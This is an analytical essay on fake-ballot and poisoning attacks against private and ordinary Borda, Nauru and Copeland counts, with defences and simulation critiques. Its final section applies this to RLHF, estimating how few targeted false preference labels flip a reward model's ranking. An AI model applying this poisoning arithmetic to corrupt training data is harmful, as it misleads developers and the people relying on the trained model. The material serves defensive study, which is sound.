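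Keeping the exact totals secret gave little protection in these tests. Attackers who knew only the noisy published frequencies did at least 90% as well as those who knew the true frequencies, and attackers who knew little more than the order of the items did at least 80% as well.

The order of the steps also matters when a model learns from people's preferences. According to *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), corrupting the labels after the privacy step, rather than before it, adds a factor to the error bound.

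Strong privacy can also hinder an adversary who wants an exact result. In *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) consider an adversary who wants to move a published mean and variance to exact target values. Writing the reports directly again required fewer fake users than lying to the randomiser, but this adversary did better when privacy was weak, because there was less noise to push the estimate off target. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the adversaries have different goals. An adversary who only wants the runner-up to win can overshoot, and benefits from the heavier weight that strong privacy gives each report. One who wants a believable result, such as a win by exactly two points, has to control the final scores closely, and privacy noise makes that harder.

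## Testing Borda and Nauru by simulation

Wang and colleagues simulated private Borda and Nauru counts to measure the distortion from fake ballots and disguised views. Their results support their ranking of the three randomisers. However, an organiser can't use the results to work out how many fake ballots a count can withstand, because the experiment's fake ballots were random, and an adversary who knows the front-runners can do far more damage with the same number.

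### How the experiment worked

Each trial first gave every option a popularity scale, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each voter then drew a new random number between 0 and 1 for every option, multiplied it by that option's scale, and ranked the options by the results. Voters' rankings therefore differed but tended to follow the order of the scales. For example, if two options have scales of 0.9 and 0.6, a voter prefers the first with probability 1 − 0.6/(2 × 0.9), or 67%.

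| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Rule | Borda, Nauru |
| Options (d) | 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Honest voters (n) | 1,000, 10,000, 1,000,000 |
| Fake ballots or views | 0.1%, 1% or 5% of n |
| Privacy level (ε) | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |
| Randomiser | Laplace, weighted sampling, additive |
| Trials per result | 400 |

The attack runs used eight options and 10,000 honest voters, and 0, 10, 100 or 500 fake ones. In the data amplification runs, the adversary drew ballots at random from all possible rankings and passed them through the randomiser. In the view disguise runs, the adversary knew the two front-runners and chose the private view that most helped the runner-up against the leader.

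### What Wang and colleagues found

With 10,000 voters and no attack, weighted sampling reduced the total variation error by an average of 25% compared with Laplace noise, and the additive mechanism by 50%. The difference between those two methods grew with the number of options. The error formulas from the last section give similar results. For eight options and ε = 1 under Borda, they imply total variation errors of about 2.9 points for Laplace, 2.1 for weighted sampling and 1.3 for the additive mechanism.

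Wang and colleagues describe the effects of the two attacks as follows:

| Attack | No effective impact | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random fake ballots | below 1% | above 5% |
| Disguised views | below 0.1% | above 1% |

Weighted sampling and the additive mechanism had smaller errors than Laplace noise in every attack. The four marks come from the total variation error under Borda. Wang and colleagues also plot the accuracy of winner, the loss of winner and the maximum absolute error for Borda, and all four measures for Nauru, but give no separate marks for these. They ran no simulations above 5%, so the "above 5%" mark is based on the run with exactly 500 fakes.

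The accuracy results are harder to accept. Wang and colleagues report that the additive mechanism found the right winner more than 80% of the time with 1,000 voters and ε of at least 1. With k = 1, the mechanism's published winner is the option named in the most reports. With eight options and ε = 1, the honest winner should get about 154 of the 1,000 reports on average and the runner-up about 149. The difference has a standard deviation of about 17 reports, so the honest winner would beat the runner-up only about 60% of the time, and it must also beat six other options. Even if all 1,000 voters cast the same ballot, it would beat the runner-up only 81% of the time.

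The paper also reports nearly 100% accuracy for all three methods with 100,000 voters, even at ε below 1. The same calculation gives about 90% for the additive mechanism at ε = 1, and less at lower ε. The simulations may have used more voters or larger leads than the paper describes. The paper's settings list 1,000,000 voters as the largest electorate, but its results refer to 100,000. It would be safer to rerun the experiment before relying on these accuracies.

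### How much of the harm is real

The "significant harm" from 5% random ballots may depend mostly on the denominator. The next table shows the total variation error that the formulas predict for Borda under the additive mechanism at ε = 1.

| Fakes | Random ballots, totals ÷ n | Random ballots, totals ÷ (n + f) | Disguised views, totals ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
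| 100 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

Random ballots cause a visible jump at 5% only if the aggregator divides by n, which suggests that Wang and colleagues did so. With that denominator, most of the extra error comes from an equal rise of 0.175 points in every option's expected average, which doesn't change the gaps between options. A real aggregator doesn't know n and would divide by the number of reports it received, which removes most of this error. Disguised views cause a real jump with either denominator.

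The experiment also has no run without privacy noise. Even at ε = 3, the weakest privacy setting tested, noise alone produces a total variation error of about 0.6 under the additive mechanism. In a count without noise, 100 random ballots would cause an error of about 0.1 and 500 would cause about 0.5, so the noise completely hides the effect of 100 ballots.

For Laplace noise, the size of the disguised views may be wrong at most privacy levels. The printed formula omits ε, so it gives the runner-up 102.9 points at every level. A correct 95% cut-off would give about 39 points at ε = 3 and 966 at ε = 0.1. If the simulation used the printed formula, it overstated the attack on Laplace noise when privacy was weak and greatly understated it when privacy was strong.

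### Two differences between the attacks

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that a count is more sensitive to disguised views than to fake ballots. But their experiment can't show how much more, because the disguised views were targeted and skipped the randomiser, while the fake ballots were untargeted and went through it.

A fair comparison needs all four combinations. The next table adds random fakes to the last section's figures for 500 targeted ones, under Borda and the additive mechanism at ε = 1:

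| Points taken off the leader's lead | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Through the randomiser | 0, give or take 680 | 3,500, give or take 660 |
| Written directly | 0, give or take 680 | 30,300 |

The experiment covers only the top left and bottom right cells. The two random cells are identical because a random ballot that goes through the additive mechanism is equally likely to name each option, as is an adversary who picks a view at random. Skipping the randomiser therefore helps an adversary only if they have a target, in which case it multiplies the effect by 8.7.

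### Why 1% is not a safety margin

Of the combinations not tested, targeted ballots without privacy noise matter most to an ordinary poll. We can calculate the result for this case with the injection formula once we know the typical lead in this simulated population.

Let a and b be the two highest popularity scales. The leader's expected Borda lead per voter is then

(1 − b/a) × (1 + (sum of the other scales)/(2b))

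Averaged over uniformly drawn scales, this comes to (d + 2)/(4d) points. With eight options it is 0.3125 points per voter, or 3,125 points among 10,000 voters. Each targeted ballot removes 7 points, so the adversary needs about 450 on average. A similar calculation for Nauru gives about 930. The leads vary widely from one trial to the next, so smaller attacks often work too:

| Targeted ballots among 10,000 honest ones | Borda winner changes | Nauru winner changes |
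|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 2% of counts | 1% |
| 100 (1%) | 18% | 9% |
| 500 (5%) | 66% | 39% |

By contrast, 500 random ballots would change the Borda winner in only about 1% of counts. An organiser who took 500 fake ballots as a safe limit would get the wrong winner in nearly one Borda count in five if an adversary knew the front-runners. Nauru is more robust here, as it was in the Mallows populations with strong agreement.

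The limit would also change with the number of options. In this population, the average number of targeted Borda ballots needed falls from about 12.5% of n with four options to 4.5% with eight, 1.9% with 16 and 0.9% with 32. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks only with eight options.

The shared order also explains why Wang and colleagues found that results were more accurate with larger electorates. As more people vote, the winner's lead grows faster than the privacy noise. Under impartial culture it doesn't, so adding voters wouldn't improve accuracy. At ε = 1 with eight options, the additive mechanism would pick the honest winner only slightly more often than a random draw would, however many people voted.

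### Later experiments

Several later studies fill part of the gap, though none of them adds fake Borda or Nauru ballots both with and without privacy noise.

Zhan and colleagues come closest to separating an attacker's access from its aim. They compare their targeted attacks with two baselines, in which fake users submit either random inputs or random outputs. But they study what is in effect a plurality count, where voters rank nothing below first place. *Robustness of Locally Differentially Private Graph Analysis Against Poisoning* (2022) also distinguishes false inputs from false responses, for data about networks of people. It treats false inputs as a special case of false responses, since an adversary who controls the response can always imitate an honest randomiser, and finds that the two do different amounts of damage.

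*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* compares the same kind of corruption, flipping a random subset of preference labels, before and after the privacy step. Its experiment trains the language model GPT2-large on 1,697 pairs of answers to financial questions, each labelled with the preferred answer. The results support the theory's prediction that corruption after the privacy step does more harm. The extra factor in the theory is (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), the same multiplier as in the two-option vote.

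*Local Differential Privacy Meets Computational Social Choice* (2022) does compare a vote with and without local privacy, but its adversary removes voters. Voters randomise their answers to opinion polls and then vote honestly in the election. The adversary sees only the noisy polls when choosing whom to remove. Privacy affects only what this adversary knows, whereas in Wang and colleagues' system it also changes the weight of each report.

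These studies usually set the number of fakes by convention. Liao and colleagues describe 5% to 20% of all users as standard practice and use that range. A fixed range can miss the number of fakes an attack needs. With eight options and 10,000 voters, 5% of all users is about 526 fakes. This is 26 times the average needed under Borda with impartial culture, but about a third of the 1,429 needed when all voters agree.

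### A better test

A tester can avoid these problems by choosing the number of fakes separately for each simulated count.

**1. Use several kinds of voters.** Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, reviewed 163 papers from three conferences. Of those that used rankings, 16% relied on impartial culture alone. The review accepts impartial culture as a common yardstick but strongly recommends adding other models. For realistic data it suggests:

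- the Mallows model
- urn models with a low level of copying, in which later voters sometimes repeat earlier ballots
- spatial models, in which voters and options are points in two or more dimensions and voters prefer nearby options

The tester should also run the simulation on real ballots, ideally from earlier polls of the same kind, and on a divided electorate. In their 2022 study of random noise, Boehmer and colleagues created divided electorates by reversing each Mallows ballot with a probability of 30% or 50%.

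The usual Mallows parameter φ is misleading when the number of options changes. At φ = 0.8, a ballot has on average 75% as many reversed pairs as a completely random ballot when there are eight options, but only 39% as many when there are 32, so the voters agree much more. The 2024 guide recommends setting this percentage directly, using a parameter called norm-φ, and calculating φ from it.

**2. Threshold for each rule.** The tester generates the honest ballots, adds them up under each rule, and divides the leader's lead by w_1 − w_d to get the threshold. Borda and Nauru may produce different winners and runners-up from the same ballots, so each needs its own threshold and targeted ballots.

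**3. Sweep around the threshold.** Suitable numbers of fake ballots are zero, half the threshold, one below it, one above it and twice the threshold. Without privacy noise, targeted ballots should always fail just below the threshold and always succeed just above it. Any other result means the code has a mistake. The tester should also run a few fixed shares, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, for comparison with published work.

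**4. Combinations to run.** Without privacy noise, there are two combinations to simulate, random ballots and targeted ballots. With noise there are four, because the adversary may also write either kind of report directly. For directly written reports, the threshold is the lead divided by the largest gap that one report can create.

With noise, the change at the threshold is gradual. Take a Borda lead of 3,125 points among 10,000 voters and the additive mechanism at ε = 1, where each disguised view removes 60.6 points and the noise in the lead has a standard deviation of about 3,000. Ignoring the other six options, the sweep should look roughly like this:

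| Disguised views | Share of the threshold | Runner-up finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15% |
| 26 | half | 30% |
| 52 | all | 50% |
| 104 | double | 85% |

The first row shows the effect of the noise alone.

**5. Reporting differences with their uncertainty.** Each attack should use the same simulated voters, and the same random noise on their reports, as the run without fakes. The tester can then report how much the attack changed the accuracy, the loss of winner and the total variation error, with the last two divided by w_1 − w_d. Each change needs a confidence interval calculated from the differences between matched trials. A table of the signed average change for each option also helps, because random fakes move every average towards the middle by an amount too small to see in the total variation error.

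Boehmer and colleagues (2022) checked whether 500 simulated elections per noise level were enough by repeating some of their experiments with 4,000. The noise level at which a winner's chances fell below 50% never moved by more than one step on their scale. For the individual elections they plotted in detail, they used 10,000 simulations per level and much smaller steps, because a winner's chances can fall sharply over a very narrow range of noise levels.

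## Defences and what each one costs

Statisticians often protect an average by discarding extreme values, but a fake ballot contains none, because it is a valid ranking that gives out the same points as every other ballot. Suppose 10,000 honest voters rank eight options at random. About 180 of them, give or take 13, will put the runner-up first and the leader last. Changing the Borda winner takes only about 20 targeted fakes on average with those same first and last choices, which is too few to stand out. The fakes don't have to match each other, because the other six options can be arranged in 720 ways.

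Fake ballots are easier to spot when voters agree. In the Mallows population with φ = 0.5, only about 20 honest ballots in 10,000 put the runner-up first and the leader last, so the 920 fakes needed to change the Borda winner would be obvious. However, the adversary can copy the ballots of real voters who prefer the runner-up. Each copy takes an average of 1.9 points off the lead instead of 7, so the attack needs about 3,330 fakes. At φ = 0.8, copying raises the number from 440 to 1,110. A filter that looks for unusual rankings can't force the adversary to use more fakes than this unless the organiser knows how many real voters prefer the runner-up.

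### Controlling who can vote

The most direct defence is to give one ballot to each verified person, as Nauru's polling officers do. If verification is perfect, there are no fake votes and the organiser can use any voting rule.

This defence will exclude some honest voters who lack the right document or refuse to show it. If a share s of honest voters drop out, each option's average score moves by s/(1 − s) times the difference between the original average and the drop-outs' average. Losing 10% of voters therefore moves the scores by a ninth of that difference. A similar share of fake ballots would move the scores by about as much if their points differed from the honest averages by the same amount.

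#### Rules that make extra votes pointless

Another approach is to let people vote under as many names as they like, but use a false-name-proof rule, under which they never gain by doing so. Conitzer, in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, also requires that nobody ever gains by not voting, and finds every rule that meets both conditions and treats all options alike. Each of these rules picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, and if not, a coin toss decides between them.

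Extra votes can't help an honest voter under this rule because they can only break unanimity, and the voter already shares any unanimous preference. But the rule hardly responds to the voters. Suppose 10,000 people submit the same ranking of eight options and the rule always draws a pair. Their favourite wins only if it is in the pair, which happens a quarter of the time. If one more voter submits the reverse ranking, all eight options become equally likely to win.

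The result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give each extra vote a price. With two options, their best rule picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, note that even a small price can avoid some of the earlier impossibility results. However, the best rule that resists groups sharing the cost of extra votes has a relatively low chance of picking the majority's choice, even in a large electorate. For four or more options, Wagman and Conitzer offer only bounds and computational methods.

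An organiser who keeps an ordinary Borda count can still deter fake votes by charging for accounts. If changing the result is worth $10,000 to a supplier and takes 440 fake accounts, the attack loses money once each account costs more than about $23. If it takes only 20, each account has to cost more than $500, which few honest voters would pay.

#### Favouring the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon accept that some fake identities will get in and use the status quo as a safeguard. If s is the largest plausible share of fake votes, a proposal to change the status quo passes only if it gets more than (1 + s)/2 of all votes. Even if every fake vote supports the proposal, more than half of the real voters must also support it. With s = 5%, it needs more than 52.5% of the vote.

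This defence makes change harder. If 5% of voters are fake and all of them oppose a proposal, it needs the support of about 55% of real voters. Once a third of the votes are fake, the fake voters can block a change that every real voter wants. Later work with Meir covers low turnout, which makes the problem worse because fake voters always vote. If 5% of accounts are fake but only a fifth of real voters take part, about 21% of the votes are fake.

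The same idea works for a positional count with an existing option to fall back on. The organiser replaces that option only if the winner leads it by more than the plausible number of fake votes times (w_1 − w_d).

### Changing the voting rule

A steeper score vector such as Nauru's takes more fake votes to manipulate than Borda when voters strongly agree, but gives little or no protection when they don't. The drawback is that the lower places on each ballot count for less.

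Reducing the number of options helps Borda more reliably in the Mallows populations. The next table shows roughly how many targeted fakes are needed against 10,000 honest voters if the organiser drops the four weakest of eight options. The last column is for Copeland's rule, which gives an option a point for each rival that a majority ranks below it and takes away a point for each rival that a majority ranks above it.

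| φ | Borda, 8 options | Borda, best 4 only | Copeland, 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 920 | 1,680 | 3,330 |
| 0.8 | 440 | 610 | 1,110 |

Whoever chooses the shortlist gains power over the result. If the voters choose it, the adversary can attack that stage too. Suppose the top two options in a Borda count go to a majority vote using the same ballots. At φ = 0.8, the leader would still win the final against about 1,110 fake ballots, but about 900 can push it into third place in the Borda count and keep it out of the final.

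Copeland resists fake votes well because a fake ballot adds only one vote to each pairwise comparison, however far apart it places the two options. In the four-ballot example, A2 beats every rival by at least three votes to one, so a single fake ballot can't change the winner, although one does under Borda. Two fake ballots ranking the options A3, A5, A1, A4, A2 are enough to change the winner under Copeland, because they tie A2 with three of its rivals.

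The main drawback is the loss of the average scores. If eight options finish in a clear order, their Copeland scores are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, whether the winner beat the runner-up by one vote or by thousands. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the organiser needs a way to break ties. Kahng and colleagues also showed, for predicted ballots, that random errors can reverse a majority that Borda would have overruled.

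#### How Borda and Copeland break down

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules in a network without a central aggregator. Each of 3,000 agents started with one ranking of seven options, and random pairs of neighbours repeatedly averaged their running scores. Honest agents' rankings came from a Mallows model with φ = 0.6, while corrupted agents all held the reverse of the model's central ranking. The researchers ran 1,000 trials at each of 25 contamination levels, from 1% to 45% of agents, and counted the pairs of options that honest agents ended up ranking in the wrong order.

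Early in the process, Copeland broke down at lower contamination levels than Borda. As the false rankings spread through the network, however, Copeland made fewer errors. We can see why by calculating what would happen in an ordinary central count with many voters:

| Share of all ballots that must be fake | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed ballots: the order first changes | 35% | 20% |
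| Reversed ballots: the whole order is backwards | 37% | 45% |
| Targeted ballots: the leader loses first place | 8% | 20% |

Borda withstands a larger share of reversed ballots than Copeland but then fails almost all at once, while Copeland fails in stages as the fakes overturn one group of majorities after another. Le Caillec and colleagues describe the reversed ranking as the worst case, but their experiment is weak evidence about an attack on the winner. Under Borda, a reversed ballot cuts the leader's lead over the runner-up by only one point, while a targeted ballot cuts it by six. Against targeted ballots, Copeland withstands more than twice the share of fakes that Borda does.

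Le Caillec and colleagues also prove that the order can't change below a certain level of contamination. With these settings, that guaranteed level is only about 1.6% for Borda and 1.4% for Copeland. For long lists, it is higher for Copeland, but a higher guaranteed level doesn't prove that a rule is harder to break.

In a separate test, 30% of 100 ballots were replaced with random rankings of eight options. Copeland then put an average of 0.07 of the 28 pairs of options in the wrong order, compared with 0.25 for Borda. Ranking the options by their median place did worst, with an average of 1.04 wrong pairs, although the median is a standard way to protect ordinary data from outliers.

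### Estimating the honest result from corrupted ballots

Robust estimators try to recover the honest result from data that include fake votes. They need an assumption about honest voters to tell honest votes from fake ones.

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, study voters who compare options in pairs. They assume that all honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which each option i has a weight w_i and beats option j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). These weights are different from the points in a score vector. Rank Centrality, a standard method, estimates the weights accurately from honest data. But if a fixed share of voters always vote for the weaker option, the method's error stays large however much data the organiser collects.

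Their alternative looks for voters who deviate in the same direction:

1. A group of voters compares one option with the same set of rivals, and each answer becomes +1 or −1.
2. The method adds up each voter's answers under every possible combination of plus and minus signs.
3. For each combination, it marks the voters whose sums are far from the median.
4. A few marked voters are normal, but if one combination marks too many, the method removes them.

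This works as long as malicious voters make up less than half the electorate by some fixed margin. Datar and colleagues prove that no method can work for all weights once malicious voters reach half. If half the voters follow one set of weights and half follow another, the data look the same whichever half is honest.

This defence requires the organiser to assign batches of questions to voters in advance. The cut-offs in the proof are so cautious that the method would remove nobody unless there were more than about 10²¹ options, so the experiments used stricter ones. In those experiments, a faster version of the method had about half the error of Rank Centrality with 200 options. When about 30% of voters opposed the true order, Rank Centrality produced a ranking close to random.

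*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) uses full rankings and assumes that all honest voters follow one Mallows model. The adversary sees every honest ballot and can replace just under 10% of them. The method alternates between estimating the shared ranking and estimating how much honest ballots should vary around it, which helps it filter out suspicious ballots. If c is the share of corrupted ballots and φ is the Mallows dispersion parameter, the error in the options' positions is at most of order c × ln(1/c)/(1 − φ), regardless of the number of options.

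The guarantee requires roughly (d/c)² ballots, times logarithmic factors. With eight options (d = 8) and 5% corruption (c = 0.05), (d/c)² alone is 25,600. A short list rarely needs such a complicated method. Liu and Moitra point out that when voters agree enough, a majority vote on each pair recovers the shared order. If fake ballots are added, this simpler method works until they make up (1 − φ)/2 of all ballots, which is 10% at φ = 0.8.

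Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, assume much less about how errors arise. They treat each ballot as a corrupted copy of one true ranking and assume only that the ballots put at most t pairs in the wrong order on average. Many rankings may fit this assumption, so their rule chooses the one whose greatest distance from any of the others is smallest. The chosen ranking has at most 2t wrong pairs, or 4t if the organiser set t too low.

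That guarantee is weak when voters disagree. In the Mallows population with eight options and φ = 0.5, honest ballots get about 5.3 of the 28 pairs wrong on average. If 5% of all ballots are reversed fakes, t rises to about 6.4, so the rule could get 12 pairs wrong, compared with an average of 14 for a random ranking.

The rule did better in practice than this worst case suggests. Procaccia and colleagues tested it on rankings by online workers, who ordered four images by number of dots or four puzzles by distance from the solution. With a reasonable overestimate of t, the rule beat all the others they tried, including Borda. However, the data contained only honest mistakes and no deliberate attack. Finding the best ranking is likely to be slow for long lists, though a computer can check every possible ranking of up to about ten options.

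#### When honest voters look like attackers

All of these methods assume that honest voters share one ranking or one set of weights, apart from random differences. This is reasonable when people count dots, but much less so when they choose a parliament or a product. Le Caillec and colleagues simulated one population in which 30% of voters clustered around the reverse of the majority's ranking. An organiser can't tell from the ballots alone whether such a group consists of real people or fake accounts.

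Removing a real minority's ballots can distort the scores more than the attack would. Suppose 9,000 honest voters rank eight options from A to H, and another 1,000 rank them from H to A. A filter that mistakes the second group for attackers and deletes their ballots causes a total variation error of 3.2 Borda points, whereas adding 500 fake ballots to 10,000 honest ones can cause an error of at most 1.52. The winner stays the same, but the published scores no longer reflect the one voter in ten who ranked A last.

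An organiser can reduce this risk by using the filter only to choose accounts for an identity check and keeping the ballots of everyone who passes.

### Publishing the margin

An organiser can also count every ballot and publish the number of fakes needed to change the result. For a positional rule, this is the lead divided by w_1 − w_d. If the count contains fewer fakes than that, the published winner would also win on the honest ballots alone, because removing one ballot can't cut the lead over any rival by more than w_1 − w_d.

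Heilman lists similar figures for close US presidential elections. Changing 269 votes in Florida would have been enough to change the result in 2000, while 2008 would have required changing 495,310 votes across seven states. Each changed vote moves the margin by two, so an adversary who could only add votes would have needed about twice as many.

After a poll closes, the formula can be too cautious, because any fakes must be among the ballots already counted. The organiser can instead calculate how many of those ballots would have to be fake for the result to be wrong. For each rival, the organiser sorts the ballots by how many more points they give the leader than that rival, then removes ballots, starting with the largest difference, until the lead is gone. The margin is the smallest number removed for any rival. For example, if 10,000 ballots are all identical, adding 1,429 fakes could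 change the Borda winner, but the existing result is wrong only if all 10,000 are fake.

#### Estimating how many fakes are plausible

A margin of 450 fakes is reassuring only if that many are unlikely, which the organiser can test by checking a random sample of voters. If the organiser contacts 300 and confirms that all are real, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the ballots are fake. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. Voters who don't reply weaken the result, because they might be fake. If 30 of the 300 don't reply, the organiser can't rule out that more than 10% of the ballots are fake.

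The organiser can then withhold the winner if the margin is at or below the plausible number of fakes, but will also withhold many correct results. In the population that Wang and colleagues simulated, with eight options and 10,000 honest voters, an organiser who allows for 500 fakes would withhold about two-thirds of Borda results even when nobody attacks. If the voters have nothing in common, allowing for only 54 fakes would withhold about 95%. After withholding a result, the organiser can verify more voters, hold another vote between the leading options, or keep the status quo.

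Privacy noise makes the margin much smaller because the organiser has to divide the lead by the largest gap one private view can create. The lead also has to be large compared with the noise.

The scores need their own margins because fakes can distort them without changing the winner. Without privacy noise, if there are n honest ballots and at most f fakes, each option's honest average lies within a range of width (f/n) × (w_1 − w_d). With eight options, 10,000 honest ballots and up to 500 fakes, the width is 0.35 Borda points. If the published average is 4.00, the honest average could be anywhere from 3.85 to 4.20.

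Publishing the margin has almost no downside if the organiser waits until voting has ended. An adversary who saw it during the vote would know exactly how many fake votes to send.

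## When learning from human feedback counts like Borda

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards. When people disagree, the standard way of fitting the reward model can rank the answers as a Borda count would, so much of the arithmetic of fake ballots also applies to RLHF.

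### From comparisons to rewards

The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry model (the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of the last section), with each weight written as e^r, where r is the answer's reward. Answer a then beats answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The program picks the rewards that make the observed choices as likely as possible.

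The model assumes that everyone shares the same rewards and that their labels differ only by chance. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the case where people's preferences differ and the program doesn't know who gave which label. They define an answer's Borda score as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random other answer. They prove that, with ideal data, one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

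The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, an answer with a higher reward has more expected wins, and so more actual wins. Ranking answers by reward is then the same as ranking them by wins, which is the Borda ranking.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the balance condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. They prove a slightly more general version of the theorem, which allows some answers to be compared more often than others.

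The four-ballot example shows the result on a small scale. Each ballot ranks five options, so it contains ten comparisons, and the four ballots contain 40. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these gives:

| Option | Borda average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 3.25 | 1.27 |
| A3 | 2.50 | 0.48 |
| A5 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| A1 | 1.50 | −0.48 |
| A4 | 0.75 | −1.27 |

Only the differences between rewards matter, so we centred these on zero. Adding the targeted fake ballot from earlier (A3, A5, A1, A4, A2) raises A3 to 0.75 and lowers A2 to 0.56, which swaps the top two, as it did in the Borda count.

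Further training can magnify this change. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for an ideally trained chatbot, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(tilt × reward), where the tilt sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. With a tilt of 5, training on the honest rewards multiplies the odds of A2 over A3 by 54. After the one fake ballot, training instead multiplies the odds of A3 over A2 by 2.6.

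### When the equivalence fails

The theorem requires suitable sampling of pairs, unlimited data and a reward that can be set independently for each answer, and real systems don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues sample every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues draw both answers in a pair independently from the same distribution, so rivals that come up more often count for more in the Borda score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much sampling can matter. Two people rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Across all their pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward.

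Now suppose green comes up less often, while red and blue remain equally common. Red's advantage comes from beating green unanimously, so it shrinks as green becomes rarer. The formula puts red first only if green makes up more than 20% of the sampled answers. Below that, blue wins. Someone who controls which answers enter the comparisons can therefore change the winner without casting any false votes.

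Language models make this easy, because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so near-duplicates share one weight. The designer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

If the pairs follow another pattern, such as strong answers being compared mostly with strong rivals, the order of the rewards can differ even from this weighted Borda order. An answer that wins half its comparisons against strong rivals may deserve a higher reward than one that wins most of its comparisons against weak ones.

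With few labels, chance affects the win rates. If an answer wins every comparison, no finite reward fits it best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep rewards finite by penalizing large ones, which preserves the Borda order when all pairs are compared equally often.

A real reward model calculates every reward from shared parameters, so raising one answer's reward also changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank one answer above another even if every annotator prefers the second, which a Borda count never does. Shared parameters also let false labels about one answer change the rewards of answers that nobody attacked.

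Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice. Fitting the same model to these choices then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule.

#### Why this doesn't work for Nauru

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with three or more options, Borda is the only positional rule whose ranking depends only on the share of people who prefer each option to each other option. Comparison data alone therefore can't provide a similar equivalence between learning from human feedback and the Nauru rule, and none is known.

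The counterexample uses two voters and three options. The ballots are B, A, C and C, A, B in the first case, and A, B, C and C, B, A in the second. Every pair is tied 1–1 in both cases, so a program given only comparisons can't tell the cases apart. But under Nauru, A gets 1 point and B gets 1.33 in the first case, and these scores are swapped in the second. A learner that imitated Nauru would need to be given each option's place in the voters' full rankings.

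### What one false comparison moves

The rest of this calculation uses Siththaranjan and colleagues' balance condition to find how many false labels it takes to change the order, for a reward that can take any value for each answer. They don't calculate this number themselves.

A full ranking of d options contains d(d − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 with eight options. A targeted fake ranking cuts the leader's Borda lead by d − 1 points. That is an average of 2/d points per comparison, or a quarter of a point with eight options. Most of the comparisons don't affect the lead because they involve neither front-runner.

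An adversary who can submit single comparisons can use every one to favor the runner-up over the leader. Suppose every pair has the same number of honest labels, and the adversary adds k labels in which the runner-up beats the leader. If the two had equal rewards, the model would predict equal win totals for them, so their actual totals would also have to be equal. The rewards therefore tie when k equals the leader's lead in wins, and one more false label puts the runner-up ahead.

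No other kind of added comparison is more efficient than a false win for the runner-up over the leader. A false win for the runner-up over a weaker option is less than half as effective, because the model already predicts that the runner-up will win most of those comparisons. A false loss for the leader to a weak option is more than half as effective, but still less effective than a direct comparison between the top two.

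In the earlier population of 10,000 voters with weak agreement (φ = 0.8) and eight options, the full rankings contain 280,000 comparisons, and the leader is ahead by about 3,080 wins. The next table shows how many false labels would erase that lead, and how many would overturn the result if the developer kept only the majority choice for each pair.

| How the adversary submits false data | All labels (Borda) | Majority labels (Copeland) |
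|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | 440 rankings, or 12,300 comparisons | 1,110 rankings, or 31,100 comparisons |
| Comparisons on pairs the adversary chooses | 3,080 | 1,110 |
| Comparisons on randomly assigned pairs | about 12,300 | about 31,100 |

Copeland's advantage over Borda disappears once the adversary can choose the pairs. Flipping one majority is enough to change the result under Copeland, so the adversary can put every false label on the pair of front-runners. Borda still counts the leader's wins over the other six options. A developer who relies on majority labels should therefore assign the pairs at random and refuse extra labels on any pair. Random assignment also means that an attack on Borda needs four times as many false labels.

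#### Thin coverage

The leader's advantage grows with the number of honest labels, so answers with few labels are easier to attack. With ten labels per pair instead of 10,000, the same population gives an average lead of three wins, which four false labels would overturn. The attack would also be hard to notice, because random variation with so few labels has a standard deviation of about six wins.

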